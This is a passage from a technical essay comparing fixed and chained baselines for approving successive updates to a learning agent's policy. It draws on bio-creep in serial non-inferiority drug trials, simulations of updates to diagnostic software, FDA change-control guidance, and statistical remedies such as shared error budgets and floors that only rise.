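The owners have to estimate V₀, and under a fixed baseline they may use the same estimate for years. If the original policy's true value is 0.80, an estimate from 1,000 runs has about a 6% chance of being 0.78 or lower. With an estimate of 0.78, the owners would believe that the floor is 0.76.

The non-inferiority test allows for this uncertainty, but only on average. A candidate with a value just under 0.78 passes 5% of the time, averaged over all the estimates of the original policy's value that the owners might have obtained. The pass rate is about 1% if their estimate was 0.80 but about 24% if it was 0.78, and the same rate then applies to every later candidate like it.

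Suppose all 20 candidates are this bad and each gets 1,000 fresh trials. If the original policy is rerun for every test, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one candidate is about 64%. If every test uses the same estimate of the original's performance, that chance falls to a little over a third. The expected number of wrong acceptances is about one in both cases, so when any occur with a shared estimate, there are about three on average. Several disappointing policies in a row are therefore a reason to suspect the shared estimate.

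This problem is fairly easy to fix at the start. Running the original policy 10,000 times instead of 1,000 reduces the standard error from 0.013 to 0.004, and every later test can reuse that more precise estimate. If each new policy is instead tested against the last one, the owners need a new estimate every time they accept an update.

### When the environment changes

Even a precise estimate of the original policy's performance can go out of date when the requests change. Suppose requests become harder and the original policy would now resolve only 70% of them. A candidate that resolves 75% is an improvement, but it fails against the stored floor of 78%. If requests become easier and the original would now resolve 90%, a candidate that resolves 80% passes despite being 10 percentage points worse.

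Owners who have promised customers a success rate of 78% can keep the stored figure as the floor, but those who want to know whether the updates have done harm need the original policy's value under current conditions.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) treats the values of both the candidate and the baseline as unknown. Its method estimates how well each policy would have done in every past run, fits a trend through these estimates and extends it into the future. It accepts the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's future value is above the upper bound on the baseline's. Each bound gets half of the error rate, so the total stays at 5%.

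Two separate bounds are stricter than one bound on the difference. With 1,000 direct trials of each policy and no tolerance, a candidate would need a lead of about 0.050 instead of 0.029. The method also assumes that values change smoothly and that the agent's actions do not cause the change, so it would not cover a sudden shift in what customers ask for. Chandak and colleagues make each accepted policy the next baseline, but owners could apply the same comparison to the original policy.

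A more direct solution is to keep running the original policy on a share of the requests. Laroche and Tachet des Combes recommend testing several policies side by side, including a safe one from the past. This leaves more requests unresolved as the agent improves on the original. If the current policy resolves 95% of requests and the original 80%, running the original on 1,000 requests for each update leaves about 150 more unresolved each time, or about 3,000 over 20 updates.

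### Judging distant policies from the original's data

Owners who want to avoid both drawbacks can judge every candidate from the records they collected under the original policy, but this works for the first few updates and then fails quickly.

The cause is the reweighting from the single-step test, which multiplies together one factor per action. Suppose a run has 20 actions, the original policy chooses between two options with equal probability each time, and every update multiplies the probability of the same option by 1.05. A run in which the agent always took that option gets a weight of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7, after one update and 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, after ten.

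| Updates | Probability of the favored option | Largest weight | Trials of the candidate that 1,000 old runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 2.7 | 950 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 130 | 230 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 17,000 | 1 |

The last column is the number of runs divided by the average squared weight, a standard rule of thumb. After ten modest updates, 1,000 recorded runs of the original policy provide about as much information about the candidate as one run of the candidate itself.

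*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proves for a similar example that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of a run. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) shows that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy can also grow exponentially, even with a common variant of the method that accepts some bias to reduce noise. It also points to an exception when the policies differ only in part, because only the parts that differ contribute to the weight. If the ten updates had changed just three of the 20 actions, the largest weight would be 4.3.

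Estimating the original policy's current value from the new policy's records would avoid running the original again, but it doesn't help. In the example with ten updates, the new policy rarely takes the option that the original took half the time, so the average squared weight is more than 23,000. It is about 785 when the original's records are used to estimate the new policy's value.

Daedalus partly avoids the problem because its performance floor is a number rather than a policy. It collects data with recently accepted policies, so a candidate only has to be close to one of those, not to the original policy. The dissertation still describes problems as out of reach when runs are very long or when candidates differ greatly from the policies that collected the data.

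### The same value with different behavior

Even if the owners could measure value perfectly, they would still be uncertain about how the agent behaves. Two policies that each resolve 80% of requests have different outcomes on 40% of requests if they never fail on the same one, and on 32% if their failures are independent.

Real models usually fall between full agreement and unrelated failures. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting point. Both were right on 78.3% of the images, but they differed on 10.4%. If these split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors on 5.2% of the images. Yan and colleagues call such errors negative flips. They note that users experience each one as a step backward and that flips can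 break software built around the old model's answers.

Better models cause negative flips too. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models graded how relevant documents were to a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was more accurate than version 3.1 with one of the prompts, but it misgraded 5.7% of the items the older model had graded correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates of smaller open models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 43 to 125 problems, and the new versions failed on 10 to 17 of these. No single warning sign reliably predicted which correct answers would become wrong.

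Flips can accumulate over many updates while the value stays the same. Suppose every update of the customer-service agent breaks 5% of all requests and fixes another 5%, so that its success rate stays at 80%. If the flips occur at random, then after five updates the agent fails on 13.5% of requests that the original would have resolved. With more updates, this figure levels off at 16%, which is a fifth of the requests the original could resolve. In practice, some requests are hard for every policy, so the real figure would probably be lower. A test against a fixed baseline wouldn't detect any of this, because every policy has the same value as the original.

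Going back to the original policy would also cause flips. Suppose an update raises the success rate from 80% to 95% and breaks 3% of requests. The update must have fixed 18%, and restoring the original would break those again. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution* also found that undoing a successful upgrade can cause substantially more regressions than the upgrade did.

The fixed comparison also becomes harder to pass as the candidate's behavior diverges from the original's. Owners can reduce noise by giving both policies the same 1,000 test requests, since requests on which both succeed or both fail give no evidence about which is better. If the two differ on 10% of requests, a candidate exactly as good as the original passes the non-inferiority test 64% of the time. If they differ on 32%, the pass rate is 30%, no better than with separate requests, and at 40% it is 26%. Testing against the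 previous policy usually keeps more of this advantage, because a candidate tends to resemble its immediate predecessor more than the original.

### What SPIBB copies under each rule

SPIBB limits the new policy's behavior directly by copying the baseline's probabilities for actions with too little data. The choice of baseline therefore affects how the new policy behaves as well as the performance it has to beat.

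Extending the earlier example from Laroche and colleagues to a second round shows the difference. Its four actions are now called A to D. The first update kept the original policy's probabilities for A and D and gave the rest to C. Suppose the second round uses only data from the new policy, which never takes B. Suppose also that these data contain enough cases of C and D but too few of A, and that the estimated values stay the same.

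| Action | Estimated value | Original | After update 1 | After update 2, chained | After update 2, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average estimated value | | 2.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Under the chained rule, SPIBB copies the zero probability for B. Under the fixed rule, it restores the original policy's 0.4, which lowers the average from 3.0 to 2.9 and loses part of the first gain, but also lets the agent try B again. If the first dataset undervalued B and its true value is 5, the chained rule will never correct the error, because SPIBB keeps copying the zero and the agent no longer tries B.

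If the owners pool the records from both rounds, the first round still provides enough data on B, and both rules lead to the policy with an average of 3.7. But neither agent tries B again, so an early mistake about B can persist. Pooling also means that old data affect both the choice of policy and its evaluation, as in Daedalus2. The published guarantee doesn't directly cover a fixed baseline with new records either, because it assumes that the baseline collected the data.

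The two rules agree on actions that never have enough data. SPIBB copies the baseline's probabilities for these actions exactly, so they keep their original values even in a long chain of updates. The softer version by Nadjahi and colleagues allows small shifts on poorly observed actions, so their probabilities can drift. A fixed baseline matters more with that version because it keeps the total shift within a single budget.

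Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant that may lower the probability of a poorly observed action but not raise it. It has no safety guarantee, yet it was safer than the standard version in their experiments. They note that this may not hold when a policy is updated many times, because the agent may then need to keep exploring such actions. Under a chained baseline, an action's reduced probability becomes the upper limit for the next update. One unlucky outcome can push that probability to zero, and it then stays there because the agent never takes the action and so never collects the data needed to lift the limit. Under a fixed baseline, the upper limit in every round is the action's probability under the original policy.

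## What happened when chained and fixed comparisons were tried?

Much of the evidence on chained baselines comes from drug trials. When an effective drug already exists, doctors usually cannot ethically give trial patients a placebo, so they compare the new drug with the existing one. If regulators approve the new drug, it may become the comparison for the next one, which is how bio-creep can start.

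### How a non-inferiority trial works

A new drug may be easier to take or have fewer side effects than the old one, so doctors may accept it even if it works slightly less well. A non-inferiority trial tests whether the loss of effectiveness is within a margin. Because nobody in the trial takes a placebo, researchers have to work out whether the new drug works at all by taking the old drug's advantage over placebo from earlier trials and adding the difference between the new drug and the old one in the current trial.

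This sum is correct only if the old drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the earlier ones. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. *Current issues in non-inferiority trials* (Fleming, 2008) states that a non-inferiority trial can give reliable evidence when the old drug has a large effect, earlier trials measured that effect precisely, and their results apply to the new trial's setting.

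The trial cannot confirm that the old drug worked. *Through the looking glass* explains that if a trial cannot distinguish an effective drug from an ineffective one, a test for superiority will probably fail, but a test for non-inferiority may succeed because the two groups have similar results. The customer-service agent's owners would have the same problem if their test requests were so easy that any policy could resolve them. In a drug trial, a placebo group would solve the problem but is often unethical.

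Patients who switch treatments also make the groups look more alike. If 10% of each group switches, a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 8. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10% of participants switch and researchers still count them in their original groups, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from the intended 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

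### A chain of eleven simulated trials

In *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010) simulated how often a chain of trials leads to the approval of a useless drug. They measured a drug's effect by a hazard ratio, defined here as the rate of bad events (such as deaths) on placebo divided by the rate on the drug. A ratio of 1.5 means events are 1.5 times as frequent on placebo as on the drug, a ratio of 1 means the drug does nothing, and a ratio below 1 means it does harm.

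Each new drug had to keep at least half of the old drug's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale so that effects add up along the chain. Let S be the logarithm of the old drug's hazard ratio in earlier trials. Let D be the logarithm of the event rate on the old drug divided by the rate on the new one, so that D is positive if the new drug does better. The new drug passes if

D + S/2 > 1.96 · √( σ_D² + σ_S²/4 )

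where σ_D and σ_S are the standard errors of D and S. If every new drug kept exactly half of its predecessor's effect, the hazard ratio would fall from 1.5 to 1.22, then 1.11, then 1.05. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted a drug as ineffective at 1.10 or below, so three approvals could be enough.

The test is hard to pass in practice. One example involves docetaxel, a lung cancer drug with an estimated hazard ratio of 1.78 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.14 to 2.86. Its successor, pemetrexed, was tested against it in a trial designed to stop after 400 events. Because both estimates were uncertain, pemetrexed had to look about 1% better than docetaxel to show that it kept half of docetaxel's effect. A common but stricter method, which replaces docetaxel's estimated effect with the lower end of its confidence interval, would have required pemetrexed to look about 14% better.

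Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated 1,000 chains of drug trials for each combination of settings. Each chain began with a placebo-controlled trial of a drug with a true hazard ratio of 1.5. Ten non-inferiority trials followed, with 500 patients in each group, and each trial stopped after 100, 376 or 500 events. They drew the new drugs' effects from a bell curve, and the approved drug with the highest estimated effect became the comparison drug in the next trial.

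They then broke the constancy assumption by varying the share of patients who could benefit from this type of drug. In one version, the share varied randomly from trial to trial, with an average of 77%. In the other, it fell steadily from 95% in the first trial to 45% in the last, as might happen if patients who respond well stop joining trials because they already have a drug that works. The table gives the percentage of chains in which at least one ineffective drug was approved.

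| Average hazard ratio of new drugs | Spread (log scale) | Events per trial | Constant effects | Share varies randomly | Share falls steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.10 | 100 | 0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 1.36 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1.17 | 0.05 | 100 | 4.5% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| 1.17 | 0.10 | 100 | 6.0% | 13.3% | 16.3% |
| 1.17 | 0.10 | 500 | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| 1.17 | 0.50 | 100 | 1.1% | 4.5% | 8.2% |

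Bio-creep was rare when drug effects were constant. In the second row's setting, the median comparison drug still had a true hazard ratio of 1.50 after 11 trials, and only 5% of chains had one below 1.29. When the new drugs were mostly weak, with an average hazard ratio of 1.17 and a spread of 0.10, about 27% of the drugs tested were ineffective, but only 6% of chains approved an ineffective one.

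One reason is that a new drug must do well to pass a small trial. With 100 events and an accurate estimate of the first drug, it passes only if events are at least about 1.27 times as frequent on the old drug as on the new one. A drug that passes has therefore usually beaten the old one in the data. With a very wide spread of 0.50, the chain also included some excellent drugs, which raised the standard for later ones.

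Larger trials helped much less when the share of patients who could benefit kept falling. Suppose the old drug has a true hazard ratio of 1.5 and the new one does nothing. With constant effects, the new drug has about a 0.2% chance of passing with 100 events, and about 1 in 30,000 with 500. If only half of the patients in the new trial can benefit, the old drug's effect is halved, and so is its advantage over the useless drug. The formula still uses the old drug's full earlier effect, so the useless drug lies exactly on the margin and has a 2.5% chance of passing, no matter how large the trial is. If fewer than half can benefit, a larger trial makes the useless drug more likely to pass.

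The first trial also mattered a lot. Everson-Stewart and Emerson looked at chains with a steadily falling share, an average hazard ratio of 1.36 for new drugs, a spread of 0.10 and 100 events per trial. In chains that later approved an ineffective drug, the first trial's estimate of the original drug's hazard ratio averaged about 1.93, compared with 1.74 in the other chains and a true value of 1.5. An inflated S makes every later test easier to pass. When they ignored the uncertainty in S altogether, up to 48% of chains approved an ineffective drug and 36% a harmful one.

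### When new drugs decline with the standard

The low rates also depend on an assumption in the simulations above, that the average quality of new drugs does not depend on the current standard. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried new drugs that were on average slightly worse than the standard at the time, by 0.10 on the log scale, with a small spread of 0.05. The share of patients who could benefit again fell steadily, and each trial stopped after 100 events. Ineffective drugs now appeared in 23.3% of chains and harmful ones in 12.7%, while neither appeared when the average stayed at 1.36.

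This fits the model of average drift above, in which a chain keeps falling only if the candidates get worse along with it. Everson-Stewart and Emerson tested these declining candidates only together with a failing constancy assumption, so their results do not show how much the candidates matter alone. With a wide spread of 0.50, letting the candidates follow the standard could help, because a chain that found a much better drug then received better candidates. For example, when new drugs were on average as good as the standard, the rate of ineffective approvals fell from 6.6% to 2.3%.

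*A simulation study evaluating bio-creep risk in serial non-inferiority clinical trials* (2015) reached the more worrying conclusion that the risk of approving insufficiently effective treatments may be great even when the comparison drug's effect is constant. But it used a stricter definition of harm. It considered new antibiotics for pneumonia, where a drug could be unacceptable because it was meaningfully less effective than the best existing one, even if it was much better than no treatment.

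The 2010 results also depend heavily on the definition. In the setting where 0.6% of chains approved an ineffective drug, about 5% of approved drugs had lost more than half of the first drug's effect. Chains averaged 3.25 approved drugs each, so that is more than ten such drugs per 100 chains.

The 2015 study identified three causes that trial designers can influence: the choice of comparison drug, the margin, and bias in the estimate of the comparison drug's effect. It recommends comparing new drugs with the best available treatment. Everson-Stewart and Emerson had found little difference between choosing the comparison drug with the highest estimated effect and choosing the one that a useless drug was most likely to pass against. They explain that effect estimates for late drugs in a chain tend to be too high, which makes it easier for a new drug to pass, but also uncertain, which makes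 it harder. However, they tested this only with constant effects and counted only drugs that were nearly useless or harmful.

### Evidence from real trials

There is less evidence about how much effectiveness real treatments have lost. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, searched for all trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov between 2000 and 2007 whose main aim was to show non-inferior efficacy. They wanted to estimate the true differences between new and old treatments, both for all the new treatments tested and for those that passed.

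*Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, an observational study of registered and published trials, concludes that the choice of margin does not prevent treatment effects from declining on average. It also warns that researchers may choose wide margins to avoid the time and cost of very large trials. But because these trials are single steps from many areas of medicine, they can show that a typical new treatment is slightly worse than its comparison, but not that losses accumulated in any one disease.

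Losses could add up this way in heart devices. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, found studies of stents and artificial valves with relative margins above 1.5. It also raises the concern that manufacturers test each generation only against the previous one. If each of three generations in a row multiplied the rate of bad events by 1.5, the final rate would be 3.4 times the original. The review adds that the expected benefits of a new device may not exist. Doctors hoped that stents which dissolve in the body would cause fewer late blood clots, but a comparison with ordinary drug-coated stents showed that such hopes can be wrong.

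*A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine prevention, recommends basing the margins of later trials at least partly on the placebo-controlled trials that first established the comparison drug. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* describes a way to find how short a treatment can be by testing all the lengths in one trial, so that no shortened course becomes the standard for the next. A chain of trials might instead test a 12-day course against a 14-day one, then 10 days against 12 and 8 against 10.

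### Updates to diagnostic software

A manufacturer can update software far more often than it can replace a drug. Feng and colleagues simulated frequent updates to medical software that classifies patients as sick or healthy. They let the manufacturer propose any change, including harmful ones, partly because companies have sometimes changed products for financial reasons, such as extending a patent.

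The two measures are sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared). Neither may fall by more than 0.05, and at least one must rise. A regulator might want such a rule because many useful updates involve a trade-off between the two.

One of their examples is ContaCT, real software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans. It had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% in the manufacturer's evaluation. Suppose four updates each lower one of these measures by 4.5 percentage points and raise the other by 0.5, alternating which one they lower.

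| Version | Sensitivity | Specificity | Acceptable compared with the last version? | Acceptable compared with the original? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 89.0% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 82.5% | 89.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Update 2 | 83.0% | 85.0% | Yes | No, neither measure is higher |
| Update 3 | 78.5% | 85.5% | Yes | No, and sensitivity is outside the margin |
| Update 4 | 79.0% | 81.0% | Yes | No, and both are outside the margin |

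Acceptability is therefore not transitive, unlike exact stochastic dominance. The problem arises only with both a margin and more than one measure, because neither measure could fall if the margin were zero, and a single measure would have to rise with every update.

### The two rules compared

In each simulation, the manufacturer proposed a new model at every time point. The approval rule tested it on newly collected patient data and could test it again at a few later time points as data accumulated. The chained and fixed rules both used an error rate of 5%. Feng and colleagues also included a rule that approved every update and one that approved none, and they repeated each simulation 50 times.

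Their four main simulations differed in the models that the manufacturer proposed:

- **Slow decline.** The models made the alternating trade-offs described earlier, losing 0.025 on one measure and gaining 0.0125 on the other each time.
- **Rise and fall.** The models improved for 15 time points, then alternately got worse and better for ten time points each.
- **Retraining.** The manufacturer retrained the same type of model on a growing set of patient data.
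- **Large gains.** Each model was better than the approved one by 4% on both measures.

The table averages sensitivity and specificity. The first two columns of results are for the last approved model. The other two are averages over the whole simulation, which are lower when good updates take longer to be approved.

| Approval rule | Slow decline, at the end | Rise and fall, at the end | Retraining, average | Large gains, average |
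|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Approve everything | uninformative | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Fixed baseline | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Chained baseline | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| All earlier versions, limited errors | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Same, with credit for proven gains | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

In the slow decline, the chained rule approved about nine updates over 200 time points. Specificity fell from 0.787 to 0.719 and sensitivity from 0.788 to 0.715. The margin would have allowed much larger drops, but the software still became clearly worse on both measures. The fixed rule approved about one update on average, because a second trade-off would have put both measures below the original's. It ended with a specificity of 0.778 and a sensitivity of 0.779.

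When the models' performance rose and fell, the chained rule did better. It approved about three updates over 100 time points and ended at 0.80. In the declining phases, both measures got worse together, so the proposed models were no better than the approved one. The fixed rule compared them with the original model at 0.70, and most were still better than that. It approved about 42 updates, including many that lost earlier gains, and ended at 0.75.

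That final gap of 0.05 depends partly on timing, because the simulation stopped during a decline. Over the whole simulation, the fixed rule averaged 0.77 and the chained rule 0.79. The fixed rule was only slightly better than approving everything, which averaged 0.76.

These results do not show that either rule is better in general. The slow decline used a sequence of trade-offs designed to exploit the chained rule, while the rise and fall used declines that the chained rule could easily detect. With retraining and large gains, where most proposals were real improvements, the two rules performed about equally well, and approving every proposal did best.

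### Testing against every approved version

Feng and colleagues propose a stricter rule that tests each candidate against all previously approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. If several candidates are being tested at once and one is approved, the others must also pass a comparison with it.

All the tests of one candidate can use the same error rate, with no correction for the number of tests, because the candidate must pass every one. Suppose a candidate is acceptable compared with the original and the first update, but not compared with the second update. It is wrongly approved only if it passes the comparison with the second update. The probability of that is at most that test's error rate, and the other tests cannot increase the probability of approval.

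The number of candidates still matters, so the rule limits the total error rate. Feng and colleagues set the limit at 0.2 for any window of 15 time points. Each new candidate uses part of that limit until its tests leave the window. If the limit is divided evenly, each candidate gets an error rate of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under the simpler rules.

They prove that the expected number of bad approvals in any window is then at most 0.2, where a bad approval is one that is unacceptable compared with any previously approved version. The proof assumes the patient population stays the same. Over 200 time points, however, the limit allows about 2.7 bad approvals on average. A single budget for all future updates would prevent this, but it would gradually run out and leave almost no chance of approving anything.

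A second version of the rule allows more bad approvals when the software improves. It marks an approved model as a new benchmark if tests show that it is better than the previous benchmark. The expected number of bad approvals in a window may then be up to 0.2 × (1 + the expected number of new benchmarks). If four new benchmarks are expected, for example, the limit is 1.0 instead of 0.2.

Feng and colleagues count benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals. Suppose one model has 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity, and another has 85% and 91%. Each is an acceptable replacement for the other, so a manufacturer could switch back and forth and collect an approval each time. Neither would become a new benchmark, because neither is better on both measures.

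Both versions avoided the worst results of the simpler rules. They ended at about 0.78 in the slow decline, like the fixed rule, and at 0.80 in the rise and fall, almost exactly like the chained rule. In both simulations, they approved only one or two updates on average. They were also slower to approve good updates. With retraining, their average score was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the chained rule and 0.93 for approving everything. All the rules that allowed updates ended at about the same level there, so the lower average came from patients waiting longer for better software.

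Earning extra budget helped little. With retraining, improvements were too gradual for the tests to find many new benchmarks. With large gains, the average rose only from 0.753 to 0.757, compared with about 0.770 for the chained rule. The paper's text gives a 4% difference between the final models of the chained rule and the second version, but its table lists both at 0.802.

### When the ranking of models changes

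The stricter rule can fail when a model that is better today may be worse next month. Feng and colleagues simulated patient populations that changed in regular cycles, with proposed models that were always worse on average than the approved one. They tested the first version of their rule under two kinds of change.

When all models got better and worse together, the rule still worked. It approved almost no updates, because the proposed model was unacceptable at every time point. When the models' cycles were out of step, a bad model sometimes looked better than the approved one, and the rule approved about 0.8 updates on average. The software scored 0.69 on average, compared with 0.71 if it had stayed unchanged. At the last time point, the gap was 0.14, but this depends on where in the cycle the simulation ended.

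Testing against more earlier versions doesn't solve this problem if all the tests use data from the same misleading period. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using their rules. They also suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

Testing real software is also difficult because it requires knowing which patients were actually sick. Feng and colleagues discuss a blood test for early cancer detection, where finding this out may take months. A positive result may also lead doctors to examine a patient more closely, which changes who receives a diagnosis. Their simulations assume representative data and do not cover software that recommends treatments, so they are only indirect evidence about policies that affect their own future data.

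### Which version US regulators use

Feng and colleagues were responding to a 2019 proposal by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that has since become policy. A manufacturer can now submit a medical device with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. IMDRF (2026), from an international forum of medical device regulators, describes the same kind of plan.

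FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that manufacturers compare each newly modified device with both the original and the last modified version. It also recommends assessing the combined effect of all the planned changes. A similar rule for the customer-service agent would reject a policy that fell too far below 0.80 or lost too much of a recent gain.

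The recommendations are not binding, and each manufacturer proposes its own acceptance criteria and statistical tests for the FDA to review, so the amount of protection can vary. A generous margin in both comparisons could still let the software get noticeably worse. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer must normally abandon it, but may repeat the test if an investigation finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan itself. Repeating a test may be justified, but each repeat gives a bad update another chance to pass.

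A manufacturer seeking clearance for a new device makes a different comparison. Under a common procedure known as 510(k), it shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. If modified versions could serve as predicates, small losses in one product could lower the standard for the next. For changes made under a plan, the U.S. Code, in *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, has prevented this since December 2022 by allowing only the version that the FDA cleared or approved before those changes to serve as the predicate. For 510(k) devices, the planned changes must also keep the device substantially equivalent to its own predicate.

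The baseline can still move at a later clearance. Under the 2024 recommendations, the modified device can become a predicate if the manufacturer submits it in a new 510(k) application and the FDA clears it. The FDA says it does not intend to review again whether changes made under the earlier plan were adequate, but it does need to understand how the device performs now. In August 2025, the FDA issued a new version of the recommendations, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the new version explains when a change still requires a new application.

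The FDA does not use a fixed numerical tolerance, but the running example can illustrate the effect of such a reset. Suppose the owners make 20 updates under four successive plans of five updates each. Each plan starts from the latest version, and no update may be more than 0.02 worse than that starting version. The value could then fall by 0.02 per plan, from 0.80 to 0.72. With a fixed baseline it could fall only to 0.78, and with a chained one it could fall to 0.40.

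## Can an update rule protect both the original level and later gains?

If the customer-service agent has improved from 0.80 to 0.90, it can lose 0.02 with every update under a chained baseline, or fall to 0.78 in one step under a fixed baseline. Testing against all earlier versions, as Feng and colleagues proposed, guards against both but delays good updates. The table lists six other approaches.

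| Approach | Protects the original level? | Protects later gains? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share one error budget among all tests | With a fixed baseline | Only against test errors, with a chained baseline | More data per test |
| Raise the floor after each accepted policy | Yes | Up to the level that tests have confirmed | Good candidates may fail |
| Let past gains pay for later losses | On average over time | No | Runs spent on the original policy |
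| Limit the expected number of harmful updates | Usually | Usually | Long waits between updates |
| Blend each new policy with a safe one | On average | No | Less freedom to change |
| Keep updates inside a region checked once | Only against listed unsafe actions | No | A complete list of unsafe actions |

### One error budget for every test

Owners can set a total allowed risk of error for the whole series of updates and divide it among the tests. A total of 5% split equally among 20 tests gives each test an error rate of 0.25%. By the union bound, the chance that at least one guarantee fails is then at most 5%, compared with up to 64% for 20 independent tests at 5% each. Every test uses part of the total allowed risk, including tests that candidates fail.

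Hoeffding's inequality shows what this costs in data. If returns lie between 0 and 1, the following bound is below the true value with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

lower bound = observed average − √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of test runs. The logarithm is about 3 for δ = 5% and about 6 for δ = 0.25%, so the same precision takes twice as many runs. For example, a bound 0.02 below the observed average takes about 7,500 runs instead of 3,700. With the bell-curve approximation and a success rate near 0.80, the requirement rises by a larger factor, from about 1,100 runs to 3,200, but is still lower than 7,500.

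Lowering the test's error rate makes owners reject more good candidates unless they collect more data. With 1,000 trials per policy, a candidate with a value of 0.82 passes the non-inferiority test against the original 74% of the time at a 5% error rate, but only 30% of the time at 0.25%. Getting back to 74% at the lower rate takes about 2,300 trials per policy.

An equal split requires the owners to know the number of tests in advance. If they don't, they can give the k-th test this share of the total:

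δₖ = δ / [ k(k + 1) ]

The shares never add up to more than δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and all the intermediate terms cancel. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (Zhou, Li and Zhu, 2026) uses this series to let planners check a growing dataset as often as they like. If δ is 5%, the series gives the following error rates.

| Test | Error rate | Data needed for the same precision, compared with one test at 5% |
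|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 1.2 times |
| 5th | 0.17% | 2.1 times |
| 20th | 0.012% | 3.0 times |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 4.1 times |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 5.6 times |

The data requirement grows slowly, but such small error rates require a reliable bound. An error rate of 0.012% is 1 in 8,400, and a bootstrap with 2,000 redraws cannot measure an event that rare. A t-test that works well at 5% may also be far off in the extreme tail.

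An error budget makes the performance floor more likely to hold but does not raise it. After 20 updates, the floor is still 0.40 if each policy is tested against the previous one, and 0.78 if every policy is tested against the same fixed baseline.

### A floor that only rises

Owners can also protect gains by raising the floor whenever they accept a better policy. The floor starts at 0.78, and they test each candidate on fresh data. If the candidate's lower confidence bound reaches the current floor, they accept it and use that bound as the new floor. Otherwise they keep the current policy and floor.

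Suppose all the tests share an error budget of 5%. With a probability of at least 95%, every lower bound is then below the true value of its candidate. While that is the case, the agent can never fall below the floor:

1. The original policy's value of 0.80 is above the starting floor of 0.78.
2. Owners accept a candidate only if its lower bound is at least the current floor, so the floor cannot fall.
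3. The accepted candidate's true value is at least its lower bound, which is now the floor.
4. Until the next acceptance, neither the policy nor the floor changes.

The tolerance enters only once, in the starting floor, so it cannot add up.

With 2,000 test runs and an error rate of 0.25%, Hoeffding's lower bound is 0.039 below the observed average. If three accepted policies score 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90, the floor rises to 0.80, then 0.83, then 0.86. If the third policy's true value is 0.90 and 17 of the planned 20 updates remain, the agent could fall to 0.56 under the chained rule and 0.78 under the fixed rule, but only to 0.86 under this rule.

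The rule does not protect the last 0.04 because the test has not confirmed it. A policy worth 0.87 could replace the one worth 0.90 if it scored well by chance. Owners can narrow the gap by running the current policy more times. With 8,000 new runs and the same observed average, the bound would be 0.88, though each extra check uses part of the error budget.

This rule's main weakness is that it can stall. If every test has the same size and error rate, a candidate's bound reaches the floor only if its score is at least as high as the best score so far, which is usually partly luck. If all candidates are equally good and well above the starting floor, the eleventh has only about a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten earlier scores. Rejecting an equally good candidate does no harm in itself, but the rule can reject a slightly better one for the same reason.

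The error budget can make this worse. With the series above and 2,000 runs per test, the bound is 0.030 below the score in the first test and 0.048 below it in the twentieth. The twentieth candidate therefore has to score 0.017 higher than the first to get the same bound. A large test followed by smaller ones has a similar effect. If 8,000 runs have raised the floor to 0.88, a candidate with 2,000 runs needs a score of about 0.92. Owners who use this rule should therefore plan to increase the number of runs per test over time.

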